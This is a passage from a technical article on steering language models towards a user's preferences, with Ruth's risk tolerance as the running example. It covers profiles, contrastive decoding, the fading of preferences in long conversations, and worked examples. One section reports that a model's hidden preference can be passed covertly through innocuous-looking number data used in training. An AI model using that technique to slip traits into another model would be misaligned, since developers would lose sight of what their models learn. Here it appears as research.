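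Most of the targeted prompt's advantage over the full list seems to come from including the values Ruth would give up. When Poole and Jahanbakhsh removed these low-priority values from the prompt, the correlation fell from 0.363 to 0.295, about the same as with the full list. (This comparison used half as many answers, so the figures differ slightly from those in the table.) Naming only her two most relevant values may therefore achieve little more than listing all 19. Poole and Jahanbakhsh give a broader explanation, attributing the advantage to selecting the relevant values.

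In a check with 51 readers, the effect was barely noticeable. The targeted prompt raised their ratings of how strongly an answer expressed the chosen values from 4.44 to 4.62 on a six-point scale, while their ratings of other values stayed the same. The readers' ratings had a correlation of 0.48 with GPT-4o-mini's. The correlations in the table come from the automatic ratings, which may pick up differences that few users would see. Readers also rated logic higher than GPT-4o did, at 3.88 against 3.41 for the combination of adapters and targeted values.

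The study has other limits. The requests were synthetic, and in a sample of 10,000 real opening messages to a chatbot, only 92 sought personal advice and 23 of those involved a clear conflict of values. One model's judgments determined which values were treated as relevant for everybody and which counted in the score, though Ruth might see a question of loyalty where another person sees only money. Most importantly, the study measured whether the advice expressed a person's values. Poole and Jahanbakhsh explicitly did not try to predict what the person would choose, so we can't tell from a correlation of 0.37 how often the model would get Ruth's lottery choices right.

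### When the default wins

With every method that Poole and Jahanbakhsh tried, the advice matched people's values less closely when those people put power, status, achievement or wealth first. They suspect that these values conflict with the cautious, prosocial habits models acquire in training. A profile shifts these habits without replacing them, and the shift may be too small to overcome them. The cautious profile in the earlier example shifted the log odds by 1.79. If a model takes the sure money 95% of the time by default, an equally large shift towards gambling would leave it taking the money 76% of the time. Someone who looked only at the model's usual choice would conclude that the profile had no effect.

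*Steer Model beyond Assistant* reports an extreme case in which Qwen 2.5 14B was told to answer maths problems as a student who was bad at maths and still got 91% right. It got 92.5% right when told to answer as a good student.

Their remedy is to compute the model's next-token scores twice, once with the profile in the system prompt and once with a default such as "You are a helpful assistant". The difference between the two sets of scores is the profile's effect. The method, a form of contrastive decoding, adds more of that difference before the model picks a token:

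p = softmax(z_profile + α(z_profile − z_default))

The z terms are the logits, softmax turns them into probabilities, and α sets how strongly the profile is applied. At α = 0 the profile has its ordinary effect. For a choice between two letters, the formula multiplies the shift in log odds by 1 + α. The gambler's profile in the earlier example lowered the probability of taking the sure money from 0.60 to 0.45. Setting α to 1 would lower it to 0.31, and setting it to 2 would lower it to 0.20. Raising α also strengthens a profile's effect when that effect is in the wrong direction, and it does nothing when the profile doesn't change the logits.

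With α at 2, the Qwen model's accuracy as a bad student fell from 91% to 11%. The method also improved results for all five models on a test of 32 traits, including political views and attitudes to risk. The test scores from 0 to 1 how far descriptions in the prompt move a model in either direction. With one descriptive statement, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.60 without amplification and 0.73 at α = 2. With five statements and no amplification, it scored 0.85. Five unamplified statements also beat one amplified statement in the other four models, so it makes sense to write a fuller profile before using amplification.

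Amplification can also change behaviour it wasn't meant to, because the two prompts differ in more than the intended preference. At α = 2, the same Qwen model's accuracy as a good student fell to 75.5%. Llama 3.1 8B, told to answer only questions in one field, went from accepting 99% of legitimate questions to accepting 44%. Replacing the default prompt with one describing the unwanted behaviour, an assistant that answers everything, fixed this. Llama then accepted 97% of legitimate questions and still refused 55% of ordinary off-topic ones, up from 18%. For a preference about risk, the gambler's profile could replace the default prompt. If it matched Ruth's profile in everything except risk, there would be little else to amplify.

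The recommended starting value for α is between 0.5 and 1. The method roughly doubles the computation and requires access to the logits for every token, so it is mostly practical for open-weight models.

### Distance from the question

A profile can also lose its effect as a conversation goes on. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces PrefEval, a benchmark that measures this. It has 1,000 pairs of a preference and a later question, in which a model's usual answer would violate the preference. For example, a user might mention disliking jazz and later ask what to do in New Orleans. Each preference appears in three forms: a plain statement, a choice the user makes between options, and a passing remark in a longer conversation. Up to 100,000 tokens of unrelated conversation from real chats separate the preference from the question.

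Plainly stated preferences faded quickly. Accuracy fell from about 80% to below 30% after five intervening turns, and it approached zero in the longest conversations. Zhao and colleagues then tried adding a sentence just before the answer that reminded the model to consider the user's stated preferences, without repeating what they were. These are the results for questions about restaurants while travelling:

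| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns, with reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, with reminder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

After ten turns, Gemini didn't use the preference unprompted but could still find it, since a reminder that didn't restate the preference was enough to make Gemini follow it. After 300 turns, the reminder no longer helped Gemini or Claude, which suggests that they couldn't find the preference or couldn't connect it to the question. For most models, the best remedy was to search the conversation for the exchanges most similar to the question and copy them into the prompt. Stating several preferences also improved accuracy, even when some conflicted, perhaps because repeated mentions drew more attention to preferences in general.

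All three models are several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to what a current model would do. The design is still useful, because anyone can insert unrelated turns between a profile and a question and see when the effect disappears. The results also apply to preferences that users mention in conversation. A profile in the system prompt may last longer, but it too gets further from the question with every turn. Repeating the profile just before the question is safer than adding a reminder, because the model then doesn't have to find the profile earlier in the conversation.

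### Writing and testing a profile

The first thing to settle is whose choice the model is making. "You are a cautious investor" and "You are advising a cautious investor" can produce different answers, because a good adviser might tell Ruth that she is too cautious. The profile should then state the preference as a trade-off and mention what she is willing to give up. For Ruth, it might read:

> You are choosing on behalf of Ruth, using her savings. Choose what she would choose. She takes a sure amount over a gamble unless the gamble pays more than about four times as much on average. Keeping what she has matters much more to her than getting rich.

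The profile deliberately omits Ruth's age, job and home state because the model might use them to infer a preference that the profile already states. If the threshold is unknown, asking Ruth a few questions about specific amounts will give a better estimate than a longer biography.

The next step is to write several paraphrases, because wording can matter as much as content. In *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, Qwen 2.5 7B followed 57% to 64% of formatting instructions, depending on which of five equivalent wordings it received. (Contrastive decoding narrowed the range to 65% to 69%.) The paraphrases should differ by more than a few synonyms. One could reorder the sentences, another could present the preference as Ruth's answer to an interview question, and at least one should avoid the words used in the test questions.

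Suppose five wordings of Ruth's profile shift the log odds of the sure amount by 1.8, 1.5, 2.0, 0.4 and 1.6. The average is 1.46, with a standard error across wordings of about 0.28. Asking each question more times won't reduce that error much, because it comes from differences between the wordings. If the fourth wording is the only one that leaves out the word "sure", the other four may have worked because they share that word with the options.

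The opposite profile should be as close to a mirror image as possible, with the same length, the same structure and the same facts about Ruth's savings. It would describe someone who takes the gamble unless the sure amount is nearly as large as the gamble's average payoff, and who cares more about getting rich than about keeping what she has. Comparing the two separates the effect of the preference from the effect of having any profile at all. In the earlier example, the cautious profile shifted the log odds by +1.79 and the gambler's profile by −0.61. If the two descriptions are equally strong, the shifts divide into two parts:

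- effect of the stated preference: (1.79 + 0.61)/2 = 1.20
- effect common to both profiles: (1.79 − 0.61)/2 = 0.59

About a third of the cautious profile's apparent effect would then have nothing to do with caution. Perhaps any mention of an investor makes the model more careful. If so, a neutral profile that describes Ruth's savings but not her attitude to risk should produce a shift of about 0.59. If the shift is close to zero, the common part probably reflects a real difference in steerability, and the model is harder to steer toward gambling than toward caution.

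A model's choices can shift in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Ruth's profile implies that she switches to the gamble when the sure amount falls below $625, a quarter of $2,500. The test should therefore include sure amounts above and below $625, such as $1,000, $700, $500 and $50. If the model takes the sure money every time, it reflects her caution but not her threshold. If it switches at $300, the profile needs a worked calculation or a plainer statement of the rule. Describing her as even more careful would make the error worse.

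The last check is to run the same questions after 10, 50 and 300 turns of unrelated conversation, or however many the application will involve. This check compares the answers when the profile appears only at the start with those when it is repeated before the question. If the answers increasingly differ as the conversation gets longer, the application should repeat the profile.

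## Giving worked examples

A prompt can show some of Ruth's choices instead of describing her. For example, it can list eight lottery questions with the option she picked in each. The number of examples the model needs depends on how unusual the preference is for the model and how much each choice reveals.

### Examples as evidence

In-context learning can be explained as updating between two hypotheses about who is answering. Under the first, c, the answers come from someone with the target disposition, such as Ruth's caution. Under the alternative, c′, they come from someone without it. Bayes' rule gives the odds of c once the model has read the examples, x:

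p(c|x)/p(c′|x) = p(c)/p(c′) × p(x|c)/p(x|c′)

The first factor on the right is the odds before any examples. The second is how much more probable the examples are if the person has the target disposition. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the examples add evidence to a starting value.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turn this idea into a formula for a model's choices. They first assume that every example that fits the target counts equally against the alternative, so the evidence from N examples is proportional to N. On its own, this would overstate the effect of a long prompt, because earlier studies found that each additional example improves a model's predictions less than the one before, following a power law. Bigelow and colleagues therefore multiply the evidence by a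 discount, N^(−α). Since N × N^(−α) = N^(1−α), the result is:

log odds = b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the starting log odds, γ is the weight of the evidence, and α sets how quickly later examples lose value. If α were 0, each example would add γ to the log odds. The formula also assumes that the model chooses the target's option with probability p(c|x), so these are the log odds of that choice.

To see how the formula behaves, take b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, so that the evidence is the square root of N:

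| Examples (N) | Evidence | Log odds | Probability of the target choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 16 | 4 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 36 | 6 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 64 | 8 | 4 | 0.98 |

The first four examples add 2 to the log odds. The next increase of 2 takes twelve more examples, and the one after that takes twenty. The probability barely moves at first, rises steeply in the middle and then flattens out. A researcher who stopped at four examples would see a rise from 0.02 to 0.12 and might decide that examples don't work, although those four produced half the increase in log odds needed to reach a probability of 0.5.

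The target choice becomes the more likely one when the log odds pass zero, which happens at:

N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

With the same γ and α, N* is the square of b. A model that starts at log odds of −2 (a probability of 0.12) needs 4 examples to cross, and one that starts at −6 (0.002) needs 36. Fairly small differences between defaults can therefore greatly change how many examples a preference seems to require.

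In the earlier lottery question, the model took the sure $1,000 with probability 0.60, so it already favored the cautious choice before it saw any examples. The gambler's choice would start at log-odds of −0.41, and with these values a single example would reverse the model's usual answer. Examples can also fail to teach a model a risk attitude, in which case γ is close to zero and adding more examples won't help.

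Real records of choices are rarely this consistent. Even Ruth buys lottery tickets. The derivation by Bigelow and colleagues has a more general form that covers examples of both kinds. If k of the N examples contradict the target, the log odds are:

log odds = b + γN^(−α)(N − 2k)

If 4 of 16 examples contradict the target, the evidence falls from 4 to 2, and the probability of the target choice falls from 0.50 to 0.12, the same probability as after four consistent examples. This is only a prediction, because Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to sets in which every example matched the target.

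### How well the formula fits

In their main tests, Bigelow and colleagues used five dispositions that models rarely express by default, including moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each disposition has 1,000 statements, and the model is asked whether it would say each one. Someone with the disposition would answer "Yes" to half of them and "No" to the other half, so a model can't do well by repeating one answer. The researchers put up to 128 answered examples in the prompt as earlier turns of a conversation, then recorded the probability the model gave to the answer that fitted the disposition. They tested 25 different numbers of examples and averaged over 100 random sets for each.

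The three main models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, all instruction-tuned. In each one, the probability of the matching answer followed the predicted S-shaped curve. The correlation between predicted and observed probabilities on held-out data was 0.98 for Llama and Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma.

The held-out data came from different strengths of activation steering, and the fitted data already included every number of examples from 0 to 128. The high correlations therefore show that one formula describes the whole range well, but they do not show that a researcher could predict the effect of 128 examples from the effect of 8. Because the curves all rise from near 0 to near 1, any formula that puts the rise in about the right place will also have a high correlation.

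Activation steering shifted the curve without changing its basic shape. To build the steering vector, Bigelow and colleagues took the average activations for answers that matched the disposition and subtracted the average for answers that didn't. They then modelled its effect as an extra term:

log odds = am + b + γN^(1−α)

The strength of the vector is m, and a is its effect per unit of strength. In the illustration above, steering that added 2 to the log odds would lower the crossing point from 16 examples to 4, and steering that subtracted 2 would raise it to 36. The correlation between predicted and observed crossing points was 0.97 for Llama and Gemma and 0.91 for Qwen. The effects added up in this way only at moderate strengths. When Bigelow and colleagues steered too strongly, the models' answers moved towards 50:50. Steering had no clear effect on another small model, Phi-4-mini.

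*COLD-Steer* (Sharma and Trivedi, 2026) uses worked examples to estimate how one step of training would change the model's activations, and then applies that change directly. The examples never appear in the prompt, so the results don't show how well a model learns from reading them.

The formula also fitted quite different cases. Llama 3.1 70B needed only a few examples to adopt a disposition, far fewer than the small models often needed, and the correlation was again 0.98. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for dispositions that models already tend to express, such as an interest in science or music, perhaps because the probabilities start high and have less room to vary.

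The formula has several limits. It allows only two hypotheses, the target and everything else. That suits a yes-or-no disposition, but Ruth's choices could come from a threshold of four, a threshold of ten, a refusal ever to gamble, or a habit of picking the first option. The curve also describes averages, so it can't predict what the model will do with one particular prompt. If every set of examples made the model switch suddenly, but at a different point for each set, the average would still rise smoothly. Finally, Bigelow and colleagues estimated all four parameters from the behaviour they were explaining, separately for each model and disposition, so a researcher studying a new preference has to measure some of the curve before the formula can predict the rest.

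### What the examples contribute

An example contains a question, a choice and a layout, and any of them can change the model's answers. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested 12 models on classification and multiple-choice tasks and found that replacing the correct answers in the examples with random ones barely lowered performance. The examples helped mainly by showing which answers were possible, what the inputs looked like and how to lay out a reply.

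This makes sense for tasks the model can already do, such as recognising a positive film review, because it doesn't need correct labels to learn them. But random choices can't replace Ruth's in the same way, because a cautious investor and a gambler could face identical questions, and only their answers would tell them apart. If random choices work as well as hers, the model hasn't learned her preference.

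Later work showed that models can use labels even when they conflict with the meanings learned in training. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), Wei and colleagues reversed the labels instead of randomising them. Larger models tended to follow the reversed labels, while smaller ones mostly kept to the usual meanings. Bigelow and colleagues ran a similar test on financial news, with "positive", "neutral" and "negative" swapped around. Llama 3.1 8B learned the new meanings but needed many more examples than with the personality data. Their formula fitted this case too, with a correlation of 0.96.

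Much of the apparent gain from worked examples can come from showing the model the answer format. *PICLe* (Choi and Li, 2024) used 99 sets of personality statements from the same collection as Bigelow and colleagues. Without examples, GPT-J, a base model, couldn't follow the instruction to answer yes or no, and Vicuna gave the same reply to nearly every statement, scoring 50.1%, about chance. With three randomly chosen examples, Vicuna scored 72.8%, and GPT-J produced usable answers and scored 58.4%. Some of that improvement must come from learning how to answer, so comparing against prompts without examples overstates how much the models learned about the personality.

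Choi and Li's main question was which examples to choose. They start from the same Bayesian idea, that a statement is useful if it is much more probable under the target disposition than under the model's default. To estimate the first probability, they briefly train a copy of the model on statements about the disposition. Each statement then gets a score:

δ = log p_target(x) − log p_default(x)

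The prompt includes the three highest-scoring statements with their answers. In the mixed pool, half of the statements fit the disposition and half contradict it. The second pool contains only statements that fit, so the answer in every example is "Yes". The table gives the share of Llama 2 7B's answers that matched the target.

| How the examples were chosen | Mixed pool | Fitting statements only |
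| --- | --- | --- |
| No examples | 65.5% | 65.5% |
| At random | 79.7% | 91.5% |
| Most probable by default | 71.8% | 87.0% |
| Most similar to the question | 84.6% | 92.4% |
| Highest δ | 88.1% | 93.1% |

Choosing the statements that were most probable by default did worse than choosing at random. For an interest in literature, it selected near-duplicates about books being an important part of life. The δ score favoured longer, more specific statements, such as one about enjoying discussions of what poems mean. Choosing by probability under the trained copy alone did almost as badly, at 72.1% in the mixed pool, so the δ score's advantage came from comparing the two probabilities.

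The choice of pool mattered more than the scoring method. Restricting random selection to fitting statements raised the score by 11.8 points, and using δ then added another 1.6. More examples also helped. Ten random examples from the mixed pool scored 87.9%, almost the same as the best three. Someone who can't train a copy of the model can therefore get much of the benefit by picking clear statements and using more of them.

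All three of Llama 2's examples had the answer "Yes", but half of the test statements called for "No", so it would have scored 50% by copying the examples' answer. It scored over 90%, which shows that an unbalanced set doesn't always teach a model to repeat one answer. But the statements themselves describe the personality, whereas a lottery's options don't describe Ruth. If she always answers "A" and A is always the safe option, the model could learn the letter instead of the preference.

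The δ score needs a small change to work for choices. Everyone can face the same lottery question, so its text says little about who is answering. The score should compare the probability of Ruth's choice with the probability that the default model would make it. Suppose someone like Ruth would take the sure amount with probability 0.95 in each of three lotteries:

| Default probability of the sure amount | Evidence from seeing Ruth take it |
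| --- | --- |
| 0.94 | ln(0.95/0.94) = 0.01 |
| 0.60 | ln(0.95/0.60) = 0.46 |
| 0.20 | ln(0.95/0.20) = 1.56 |

The third example is more useful than three like the second, and the first is nearly useless. The best examples are therefore those where Ruth chooses differently from how the model would by default. But a set of only her most cautious choices could exaggerate her caution, so the examples should also include some gambles she accepts.

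The order of examples shouldn't matter if a model is only weighing evidence, because Bayes' rule gives the same answer in any order. Bigelow and colleagues averaged over random sequences, so their formula doesn't capture order effects. But Abels and colleagues, who had models play repeated games, allowed for a tendency to repeat the last move, and a model that has just seen three "A" answers might give a fourth for the same reason. *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025) treats selection, order and template as separate problems and cites earlier findings that selection matters most. Order is easy to vary in a test of preferences, so there is little reason to rely on that ranking.

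### Data that works in training but not in a prompt

An example can contain evidence that a model doesn't use when the example is in its prompt. The clearest cases come from subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a preference by training on data that seems unrelated to that preference.

In a typical experiment, researchers use a system prompt to tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats. The teacher continues lists of random numbers, and the researchers discard any reply that contains anything but numbers. They then train a "student", a copy of the original model, on the remaining lists and ask it for its favourite animal. The student never sees the teacher's system prompt. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), Qwen 2.5 7B named cats in 3.1% of its answers before training and 91.1% afterwards. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher with no special preference, named cats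 in 2.9%.

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025), which first reported the effect, also tested putting such data in the prompt as examples. The preference did not carry over, so this kind of data could change a model's choices when the model was trained on it, but not when it was only in the prompt.

A reader can learn very little about a teacher model's preferences from the numbers it generates. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) trained a simple classifier to tell number lists from a teacher that prefers pandas apart from ordinary ones. The classifier scored 0.53, where 0.50 is chance and 1 is perfect.

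Yet the lists do contain evidence of the teacher's preference. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, show mathematically that, with enough data and under mild conditions, no other system prompt fits the teacher's lists as well as the one that produced them. Qwen's average prediction error on the numbers was 0.410 with the teacher's prompt and 0.516 with its default prompt. An ideal Bayesian reader could add up that difference over many lists and infer that the teacher loved cats.

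Hu and colleagues also tested whether a language model could identify the preferred animal by reading the number data. They gave GPT-5.4-mini samples of the data and had it propose prompts over many rounds, with a score for each earlier attempt. None of its 20 final prompts named the right animal. A second method used gradients to adjust a set of vectors in place of the system prompt, then had the model put those vectors into words. It named the right animal in 18 of 20 cases. A prompt can therefore carry the preference, and the numbers contain enough information to identify it, but GPT-5.4-mini didn't do so by reading them. The updating account seems to fit examples that openly show a preference better than it fits everything a model could in principle infer.

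Stating a preference for a number in the prompt may affect a model's response. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) gives Llama 3.2 1B system prompts such as "you love 087" and then asks the model for its favourite animal. Instruction tuning had created links between numbers and some animals, including owls and eagles, but not cats or dogs. These links are a side effect of how the model represents words, and they would be a poor way to condition a preference on purpose.

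Training on such data doesn't reliably change a model's preferences either. Van der Weijden and colleagues found a strong effect in Qwen, a weaker one in Gemma and almost none in Ministral 8B. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves. The trained model named wolves in 50.4% of answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt, not far above the original 8.9%.

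The gap between training and prompting also appears when the examples are clear. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained students on subliminal data to reproduce a hidden mapping from four input numbers to four output numbers. It also gave the untrained model 8, 32 or 128 solved cases in its prompt. The untrained model never matched the trained students, and it did worse than always giving the average answer. This shows that 128 relevant examples can be too few when a pattern is complicated, which is a reason to make the pattern in worked examples as plain as possible. The experiment tested ability, though, so it doesn't show what would happen with a preference.

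### Choosing and checking a set of examples

For Ruth, the examples should reveal her fourfold threshold without making any letter or option a shortcut to the right answer. The eight examples below all offer a 50% chance of the prize:

| Sure amount | Prize | Average payoff compared with sure amount | Option listed as A | Ruth's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $400 | $2,000 | 2.5 times | Sure amount | Sure amount (A) |
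| $100 | $1,600 | 8 times | Sure amount | Gamble (B) |
| $300 | $1,800 | 3 times | Gamble | Sure amount (B) |
| $200 | $2,000 | 5 times | Gamble | Gamble (A) |
| $900 | $3,000 | 1.7 times | Gamble | Sure amount (B) |
| $250 | $3,000 | 6 times | Sure amount | Gamble (B) |
| $500 | $3,500 | 3.5 times | Sure amount | Sure amount (A) |
| $60 | $1,200 | 10 times | Gamble | Gamble (A) |

Ruth picks each letter four times and each kind of option four times, and every combination of the two appears twice, so a model gains nothing by copying the most common answer. The examples also place her threshold between 3.5 and 5. The earlier questions about a 50% chance of $5,000 aren't in the set, so the researcher can use them as a test. If Ruth can answer these questions herself, the researcher should use her real answers instead of the ones the rule predicts, even if one or two don't fit the rule.

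**Number.** Sets of 4, 8, 16 and 32 examples can all keep this balance. Each larger set should contain the smaller one, so that any difference between them comes from the added examples. The researcher measures the log odds of Ruth's choice at each size. Suppose the log odds are −4 with no examples, −2 with 4 and 0 with 16. The gain doubled from 2 to 4 while the number of examples quadrupled, so 4^(1−α) = 2, which makes α = 0.5 and γ = 1. The formula then predicts log odds of 2 at 36 examples. If the measured value is well below that, the effect is levelling off sooner than the formula predicts, and a longer prompt may not be worth using.

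The researcher should test several random orders of the examples and use the same orders in every condition. Each letter should be the answer in the final example equally often. If the model's answers follow the letter of the final example, adding more examples won't fix the problem, but averaging over orders will reveal it. Drawing several sets of questions also helps, because a result from one lucky set can look like a general effect.

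The most informative controls keep the questions and change only the answers. The first control flips half of Ruth's choices, one from each combination of letter and option. The set stays balanced, but half of its examples now contradict her rule. N − 2k in the general formula is then zero, so the choices should provide no evidence. The second control flips every choice, so the evidence should stay the same size but have the opposite sign.

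Suppose these are the average probabilities of Ruth's choice on the test questions:

| Examples in the prompt | Probability of Ruth's choice | Shift in log odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.60 | 0 |
| Ruth's choices | 0.90 | +1.79 |
| Half flipped | 0.70 | +0.44 |
| All flipped | 0.35 | −1.02 |

The half-flipped set still produces about a quarter of the full shift. That part can't come from Ruth's preference, and it probably comes from seeing the layout or from being prompted to compare the amounts. Comparing Ruth's choices with the fully flipped set, as with the two opposite profiles, gives a similar result. Of the 1.79, 1.41 comes from the choices and 0.38 is common to both sets.

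Flipping all of Ruth's choices describes someone who accepts gambles that pay badly and refuses ones that pay well, which no ordinary attitude to risk would produce. A model that follows this set as readily as Ruth's is probably learning whatever rule links the amounts to the answers. To test whether examples can move the model towards risk, the researcher needs another set with the answers a real gambler would give to the same questions. A gambler might take all eight gambles, so the chosen options would no longer be balanced, but the answers would still be split evenly between A and B because four gambles are listed under each letter.

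## Choosing between a profile and examples, or using both

Ruth's profile is about 50 words long, and her eight lottery choices take about 140. Both describe the same attitude to risk, so which one to use depends on what else each conveys and how easily she can check it.

| | Profile | Worked examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it conveys | The direction of a preference, and its threshold if the writer knows it | Actual choices, including exceptions the person wouldn't think to mention |
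| Length | A few sentences for a rule, thousands of words for an interview | Grows with every example |
| How a person checks it | Ruth can read it and correct it | Ruth can confirm each choice but can't see which rule the model will infer |
| Common failure | The model moves in the right direction by the wrong amount | The choices fit several rules, or the model copies a letter or phrase |

A fair comparison would give a model the same preference as a profile and as examples, and score both on the same held-out choices. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) tested both forms on attitudes to risk but used a different measure for each.

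### Changing a direction and matching a function

The profile experiment used the Grable and Lytton scale, a 13-item questionnaire from financial planning that measures risk tolerance. One item offers a choice between $1,000 in cash, a 50% chance of $5,000, and two larger but less likely prizes. The safest answer to each item scores 1, so the lowest possible total is 13, and a total of 33 or more counts as high risk tolerance. Six small models answered the questionnaire under neutral, cautious and aggressive prompts, with five wordings of each. One cautious prompt described a retiree who couldn't afford any losses, and one aggressive prompt described a young trader who was comfortable with high risk.

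| Model | Neutral | Cautious | Aggressive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 27.76 | 21.36 | 31.16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 25.64 | 14.69 | 42.15 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, base | 26.92 | 17.92 | 38.16 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 22.72 | 15.92 | 44.60 |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 7B | 27.84 | 24.96 | 33.32 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 24.92 | 21.48 | 31.40 |

Every model moved in the requested direction. The instruction-tuned Qwen model's score fell by 6.8 points when the request was for caution and rose by 21.9 when it was for the opposite. The score started only 9.7 points above the minimum, so the smaller change doesn't show that the model was harder to move toward caution.

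To make the examples, Wang and colleagues generated pairs of lotteries and used a target utility function to choose between them. They converted the function's values into choices with a random utility model, which added a little noise. They then prompted a model with up to 40 of these choices, told it to follow the risk attitude the choices reflected, and asked it to choose from a new pair. Accuracy didn't improve with more examples for any model, and other prompting strategies didn't help.

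The two tests measure different things, so their results don't show that profiles work and examples don't. The questionnaire detects whether a model has become more cautious. The lottery test checks whether the model's answers match one particular function on each question, and a prompt that only says "cautious" could easily fail it. Wang and colleagues describe the effect of prompts as qualitative rather than quantitative.

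The same kind of lottery choices did work as training data. Wang and colleagues tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the target's choice, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains it to favour the chosen option over the rejected one. The table shows results for the instruction-tuned Qwen model. The last column gives the target function's own accuracy, which is below 100% because its choices are noisy.

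| Target function | Attitude to risk | Supervised | DPO | Target itself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant relative risk aversion, 1 | Moderately averse | 86.0% | 88.6% | 94.3% |
| Constant relative risk aversion, 0.71 | Slightly averse | 88.5% | 94.0% | 96.8% |
| Constant relative risk aversion, −5 | Risk-seeking | 94.1% | 97.8% | 99.9% |
| Constant absolute risk aversion, 0.1 | Weakly averse | 94.7% | 96.4% | 98.7% |
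| Constant absolute risk aversion, 2 | Strongly averse | 93.0% | 87.2% | 98.6% |
| Prospect theory | Depends on whether the outcome counts as a gain or a loss | 87.1% | 88.9% | 94.7% |

DPO did better than supervised fine-tuning in 32 of the 36 combinations of model and target. Training also had the advantage of more examples. Wang and colleagues generated two sets of 10,000 lottery questions, so the trained models probably saw thousands of choices, while a prompt contained at most 40.

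The trained preference carried over to questions with four lotteries. On these, the instruction-tuned Qwen model trained with DPO was 78% to 87% accurate, compared with 25% for guessing. The preference spread much less to other kinds of risk. Wang and colleagues gave versions of the Qwen base model a 30-item questionnaire about risky activities, from betting a day's income on a horse race to riding a motorcycle without a helmet. The version trained to seek risk was the most willing to take financial risks, but the versions differed relatively little on ethical, social, recreational and health risks. They suggest that training on lotteries mainly changed the model's attitude to financial risk.

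Even on the Grable and Lytton scale, which is about money, risk-seeking training raised the instruction-tuned Qwen model's score only from 22.72 to 28.14, a quarter of the rise produced by the aggressive prompts. The rise was this small although the trained model matched 97.8% of the risk-seeking target's lottery choices. Training on the slightly risk-averse target (0.71) should have lowered the score but raised it to 23.56. The model learned a precise response to lotteries from thousands of choices, but a sentence or two about a bold trader changed its answers across the whole questionnaire. The prompts may have had an advantage because "comfortable with high risk" is close to the questionnaire's wording.

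Wang and colleagues also fitted utility functions to each model's own lottery choices, without any conditioning. The best-fitting function predicted 93.9% of held-out choices for the instruction-tuned Llama model and 82.7% for its Qwen counterpart, but only 60% to 75% for the other four. They warn against treating a fitted function as a model's risk attitude before checking how well it fits. Their accuracies for the two Qwen 2.5 7B models need some care, because they are identical for six of the seven functions, which looks like a copying error.

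### How little one lottery can reveal

Wang and colleagues conclude that attitudes to risk are harder to steer than personality, but they don't identify the cause. One possible reason is that the example choices carried very little information. Consider a question they use as an illustration:

- Option A pays $100 or $200, each with a 50% chance.
- Option B pays $120 with a 60% chance or $140 with a 40% chance.

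Under constant relative risk aversion, the utility of receiving x dollars is

u(x) = x^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ)

where ρ is the degree of risk aversion. At ρ = 0 the chooser cares only about the average, and at ρ = 1 the formula becomes ln x. The easiest way to compare the options is to convert each into its certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the chooser would value equally. For the logarithmic chooser, A is worth √(100 × 200), or $141.42.

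| Chooser | ρ | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk-neutral | 0 | $150.00 | $128.00 | A |
| Logarithmic | 1 | $141.42 | $127.63 | A |
| Highly risk-averse | 5 | $117.13 | $126.26 | B |

The preferred option changes from A to B at a ρ of about 2.9, so seeing someone choose A rules out only greater risk aversion than that. The person could still be moderately cautious, indifferent to risk, or drawn to it. All six of the study's target functions favour A, so this example could not have distinguished between them.

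Some of the targets are hard to tell apart with any lottery. At ρ = 0.71, option A is worth $143.90, only $2.48 more than at ρ = 1. If B were a sure amount, the two choosers would disagree only when it fell between $141.42 and $143.90, which will rarely happen in randomly generated questions. A profile in ordinary words has the same problem, because "slightly risk-averse" could describe either chooser.

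Experiments on other tasks support the idea that uninformative examples teach less. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compared two pools of ten examples on two tasks. The examples in one pool fit several rules, while those in the other came closer to singling out the correct rule. With the same prompt template and number of examples, the second pool gave higher accuracy on both tasks, and the gap generally widened with more examples in the prompt.

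This can't be the whole explanation for the lottery result. In one of the two question sets, both lotteries had the same average payoff. A risk-seeking target would usually choose the more variable one, and 40 examples should reveal that pattern. The models may have been unable to do the arithmetic, since they were small and Wang and colleagues capped replies at 50 tokens. Yet trained versions of the same models answered with a single letter and did well, so they could do the calculation once training had adjusted their weights. A better test would use lotteries where targets with different risk attitudes would choose differently, and would let a larger model write out its reasoning before it answers.

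### Writing a profile from past choices

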